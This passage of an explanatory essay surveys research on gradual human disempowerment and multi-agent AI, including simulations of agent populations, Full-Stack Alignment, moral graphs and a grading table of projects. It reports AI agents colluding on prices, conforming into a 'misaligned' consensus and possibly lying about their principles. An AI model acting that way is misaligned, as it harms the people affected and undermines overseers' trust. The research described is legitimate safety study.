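At the 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented research with Allan Dafoe, arguing that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens worse. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such lessons could be tested by training a language model only on texts written before, say, 1950 and asking it to predict what came next. If the model did well, people might trust it more to predict a new policy's effects. He described research on remedies as still in its "beta" stage.

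### A theory of agents made of agents

Douglas's hardest project starts from the fact that a state is made of people but also shapes them. Healthy democracies have constitutions and courts, as well as citizens who want these institutions, partly because they grew up with them. Giving individuals more power over the state is therefore only part of what is needed.

He wants a "friendly Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 name for the state, that is neither too strong nor absent. His approach would extend game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to agents made up of other agents, such as parties, firms and countries. A finished theory might explain formally why the American constitution has not led to the centralisation of power.

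The closest published work is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025). They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, which also represents how much the agent favours that outcome. They then ask when several agents can merge into one and all be better off.

Suppose two members of a planning committee mostly want a library. Both give it 90%, but one gives the two alternatives 9% and 1%, while the other gives them 1% and 9%. One can merge their probabilities by averaging them, or by multiplying them, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The second method gives √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9 for the library and √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for each alternative. These add up to 0.96, so the library's share is 0.9 ÷ 0.96, or about 94%.

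| | Library | Park | Car park | Each member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Second member alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 |
| Merged by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Merged by multiplying | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.32 |

A member's score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes, so a score closer to zero is better. Both members score worse if they merge by averaging their probabilities, but better if they merge by multiplying them, because the merged agent then concentrates on what they share.

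Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that this holds generally. Averaging cannot make some members better off without making another worse off. The same is true of multiplying when there are only two possible outcomes, because the merged agent always falls between its members. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can make every member better off. The paper also points out that a member may benefit from joining while one of its own parts does not, just as a region might gain from a federation that harms a minority in that region.

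The theorems are about the parts of a neural network, and applying them to a state would leave out most of politics. In them, the members can't threaten each other and their wishes stay fixed, whereas Douglas wanted a theory of how institutions change what people wish for. He expects the full version of that theory to be extremely hard to develop, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for early, well-aligned forms of general AI to do it. He also worries that a solution could set off a scramble for power.

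### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Research on simulated societies has advanced faster than Douglas's other three projects. He wanted to know which ideas spread among AI agents, and whether a group of agents can escape a bad situation that no member can leave alone. The method is to let hundreds of agents interact under controlled conditions. A finished simulation would correctly predict what happens when companies release such agents into a real market or ministry.

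The largest recent test bears directly on the clinic's problem. Willis and colleagues asked three AI models to write strategies for three games, telling them to look after either themselves or the group. The models turned the strategies into 9,216 short programs. The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one program. After every few games, each user compared results with another chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and type of instruction if that user had earned more. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations and repeated the process 100 times.

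The percentages show how well everyone did together, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | The temptation | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | Let others pay for something everyone enjoys | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | Let others pay to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | Take more before it runs out | 91% | 15% |

In the first game, each program either keeps one point or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. Programs in groups of 4 earned about 1.65 points on average, and those in groups of 64 earned about 1.04. The programs all obeyed their users, but users saw that selfish instructions earned more points and switched to them, until only 11% in the larger groups still asked for cooperation.

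The two columns differ in the return on contributing as well as in group size. A contributor who gives up a point gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the temptation to keep the point is nearly twice as strong. Unlike the residents of a town, the users couldn't talk, build a reputation or pass a rule. Willis and colleagues present the result as a sign of risk, not a forecast, and conclude that large groups of agents need institutions that support cooperation.

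Agents can also trap each other without any conflict of interest. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 50 copies of one model repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what the other copies thought. The researchers tried nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly every case, the chance that a copy chose opinion A followed one formula:

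chance of A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here *m* runs from −1, when every copy holds B, to 1, when every copy holds A. The model's own leaning towards A is *h*, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1, a slight leaning, a copy in an evenly divided group chooses A 57% of the time, and the group drifts towards A. If 45 of the 50 copies start with B, *m* is −0.8 and the chance of a copy choosing A falls to 11%. The group then tends to stay at about 44 for B, although every copy slightly prefers A.

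Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, but on renewable energy versus fossil fuels they returned to renewables from any starting point. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, but this only means that the groups held a view against the model's own leaning, and that leaning might itself be bad. The researchers also chose the starting majorities. The experiment does show that testing one copy alone would not reveal how 50 would behave.

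In a third experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Human Values Matter*) varied the values of 25 agents in a simulated community with three factories. Agents could share with, attack or recruit each other, and those that ran out of resources dropped out. When the researchers suppressed benevolence in all the agents, the population quickly collapsed. The sharpest change came when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. Suppressing respect for tradition produced a short boom. The main runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the factories could never become more productive, so the exact thresholds probably mean little for a real economy.

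According to Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, nobody has yet built a valid AI society. They think one would need members with goals of their own, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough members and lasting contact for new patterns to appear. An earlier simulation had 10,000 agents, but they pursued cooperative goals under rules its designers had fixed. None of the three experiments included a person, so none could measure whether people kept any influence, as research on gradual disempowerment would need to do.

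### Full-Stack Alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-authored, proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time. The "stack" is the series of layers between a person and the institutions that govern her life. In the paper's example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform tracks only daily active users, advertisers track impressions and investors track quarterly revenue. The problem with proxies that Christiano described therefore occurs at every layer.

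They blame part of the loss on how institutions record what people want. A record of choices treats an addiction and a considered decision alike. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They want "thick models of value", structured records that include why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. They list five uses:

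- assistants that help people pursue lasting values rather than impulses;
- agents that understand social norms;
- negotiators that look for agreements each side can justify to the other;
- markets that reward what people find meaningful;
- democratic regulators that can act as fast as AI.

One part of the method has had a proper trial. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) worked with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked them how ChatGPT should respond to hard questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began with "the Bible forbids it" might end up with "help her talk to a mentor she trusts". Other participants judged whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser. Their judgements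 form a "moral graph", which maps the values people consider wiser in each situation. The researchers report that 89% of participants agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

That figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but people can feel fairly treated without having influence. The participants advised on a chatbot's answers, and no institution had to follow their advice. The interviews also exclude aims that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich. Bargaining power is mostly a means, so a society could follow its moral graph faithfully and still leave people without any.

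A second trial concerns the economy. *Market Intermediaries* (2025), from Edelman's non-profit, the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposes that an AI buyer represent many customers and pay suppliers by results. For car repairs, this would work in five steps.

1. It asks drivers what they want, for example a car that runs without trouble for two years.
2. It groups drivers with similar needs.
3. Garages bid, and confident ones accept a lower minimum payment in return for a higher maximum.
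4. It sends drivers to garages according to their bids and past results.
5. An insurer or lender covers the garages until the results are in.

Airlines already pay for some engine maintenance based on how many hours their planes can fly. The institute hopes that AI can make results easy to check even when they are personal, such as whether an evening out was worth it. A reader pointed out that results often depend on the customer. For example, a gym can't make its members turn up.

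The institute planned to test this on 200 people in the summer of 2025. In *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, it requested $185,000, including $20,000 for the AI to spend on activities for the participants, and promised to compare the results with the participants' ordinary spending. Donors funded the project, and in August 2025 the institute was looking for people to test a social app. As of April 2026, its list of posts included no results. The institute acknowledged in its funding request that even a successful test would not show what happens when people try to cheat.

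Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. The Meaning Alignment Institute's announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, mentions more than 30 researchers. The programme has a definite method for asking about values but much less to offer a ministry that wants to act on the answers.

### What has changed since 2020

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most systematic agenda of 2025. It sorts failures by the agents' goals. Two delivery robots that block each other in a doorway share a goal but fail to coordinate. A clinic's assistants with different goals can come into conflict. Pricing programs that keep prices high together are colluding, which means cooperating in a way that others don't want. The report also identifies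 seven conditions that make these failures more likely, such as private information, competition that selects for ruthless agents, and goals that emerge only in a group. It lists research directions for each condition and recommends that developers test systems together instead of one at a time.

Much of this research continues work from 2020 and 2021. Hammond and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger's agenda to support the point that aligned agents can still come into conflict if their owners want different things. The moral graph is a new method in social choice, a field that Critch had rated highly. The AI buyer resembles a regulatory market in which customers, rather than a government, choose the results. All of these are forms of mechanism design, which means writing rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. The early agendas had already called for work of this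 kind.

Language models nonetheless let researchers do things that were impossible in 2020, such as interviewing 500 people about their values by machine or having hundreds of agents write their own strategies. Critch's cooperating programs had to read each other's code to build trust. Edelman and colleagues have since suggested that AI agents could commit to values instead, although this approach still needs a way to catch an agent that lies about its principles.

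The larger change is that the 2025 writers treat people's values as part of the problem. Douglas complains that readers treat gradual disempowerment as only a problem of competition. An addictive drug can harm people without giving anyone a competitive advantage, and officials would still flatter their superiors and buy votes under a world government that ended competition between states. Critch's proposal to lower competitive pressure would do little about either problem.

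Critch and Krueger's search for "human-compatible equilibria", one of the most relevant early projects, has almost disappeared from current research. It addressed a small, well-defined problem about keeping people in the system, whereas most of the newer experiments test how machines interact with each other. The 2026 study of people and AI agents agreeing on a description comes closer to that problem, but it tested whose wording people adopted, not whether people were still needed.

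### Can a goal this broad fail a test?

A sceptic could object that "aligning civilisation with what people value" rules nothing out. If people in 2040 were rich, idle and content, one researcher could call their society aligned and another disempowered, and no measurement would show which was right. A funder could support the work for decades without learning whether it was succeeding.

Defenders can reply that new fields often begin with a vague question. Douglas hopes the answer will look obvious afterwards, as he thinks information theory and game theory do now. But those fields made narrow claims very early. In 1928 John von Neumann proved a theorem about two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in 1948 Claude Shannon calculated how much information a noisy line can carry. People also remember only the vague questions that led to successful fields.

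The reply works better for individual studies than for the research as a whole. The 200 participants might prefer their own spending to the AI's. Willis and colleagues could have found that large groups cooperate, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo's theorems permanently rule out some ways of merging agents. Funders could therefore pay for projects that state in advance what would count as failure. They could also ask the designers of a proposed society to describe a decision that most people would want to reverse and show, step by step, how people could do so. A design that failed this test would be wrong on almost any view of what people value.

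### Grading the research

| Project | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align a whole civilisation | Nobody named, with no stated first step | No agreed test | Unclear | Unclear | Only an aim |
| Describe a good future | Researchers write one and invite attacks on it | A design that says who can reverse what | Cheap; writers avoid the hard trade-offs | Research still useful | Needs research first |
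| Compare historical cases | Historians choose cases before they know the result | Published conditions that others can check | Cheap; easy to pick cases that fit | One team can do it | Ready to adopt |
| Theory of agents made of agents | Mathematicians add threats and changing wishes | Theorems that explain a real institution | Cheap; may stay abstract | Research still useful | Needs research first |
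| Test AI agents in groups | Developers run Willis and colleagues' published tests before release | Results that others can repeat | Fairly cheap; models may behave differently in real use | Works for any model they can use | Ready to adopt |
| Simulate a society with people in it | Researchers add human participants | Predictions that match a real institution | Paid participants; results depend on the set-up | Research still useful | Needs research first |
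| Moral graphs | A public body interviews a random sample | A published graph and a vote on its results | Moderate; whoever defines "value" can tilt it | Works for one body | Ready to adopt |
| AI buyers that pay by results | The institute publishes its trial | Participants do better than with their own spending | $185,000 for the trial; suppliers and customers cheat | Large suppliers may refuse | Needs research first |

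The moral graph deserves its grade as a way to consult people because it has worked once on a national sample. To give people influence, the public body would also have to promise to act on what they said.
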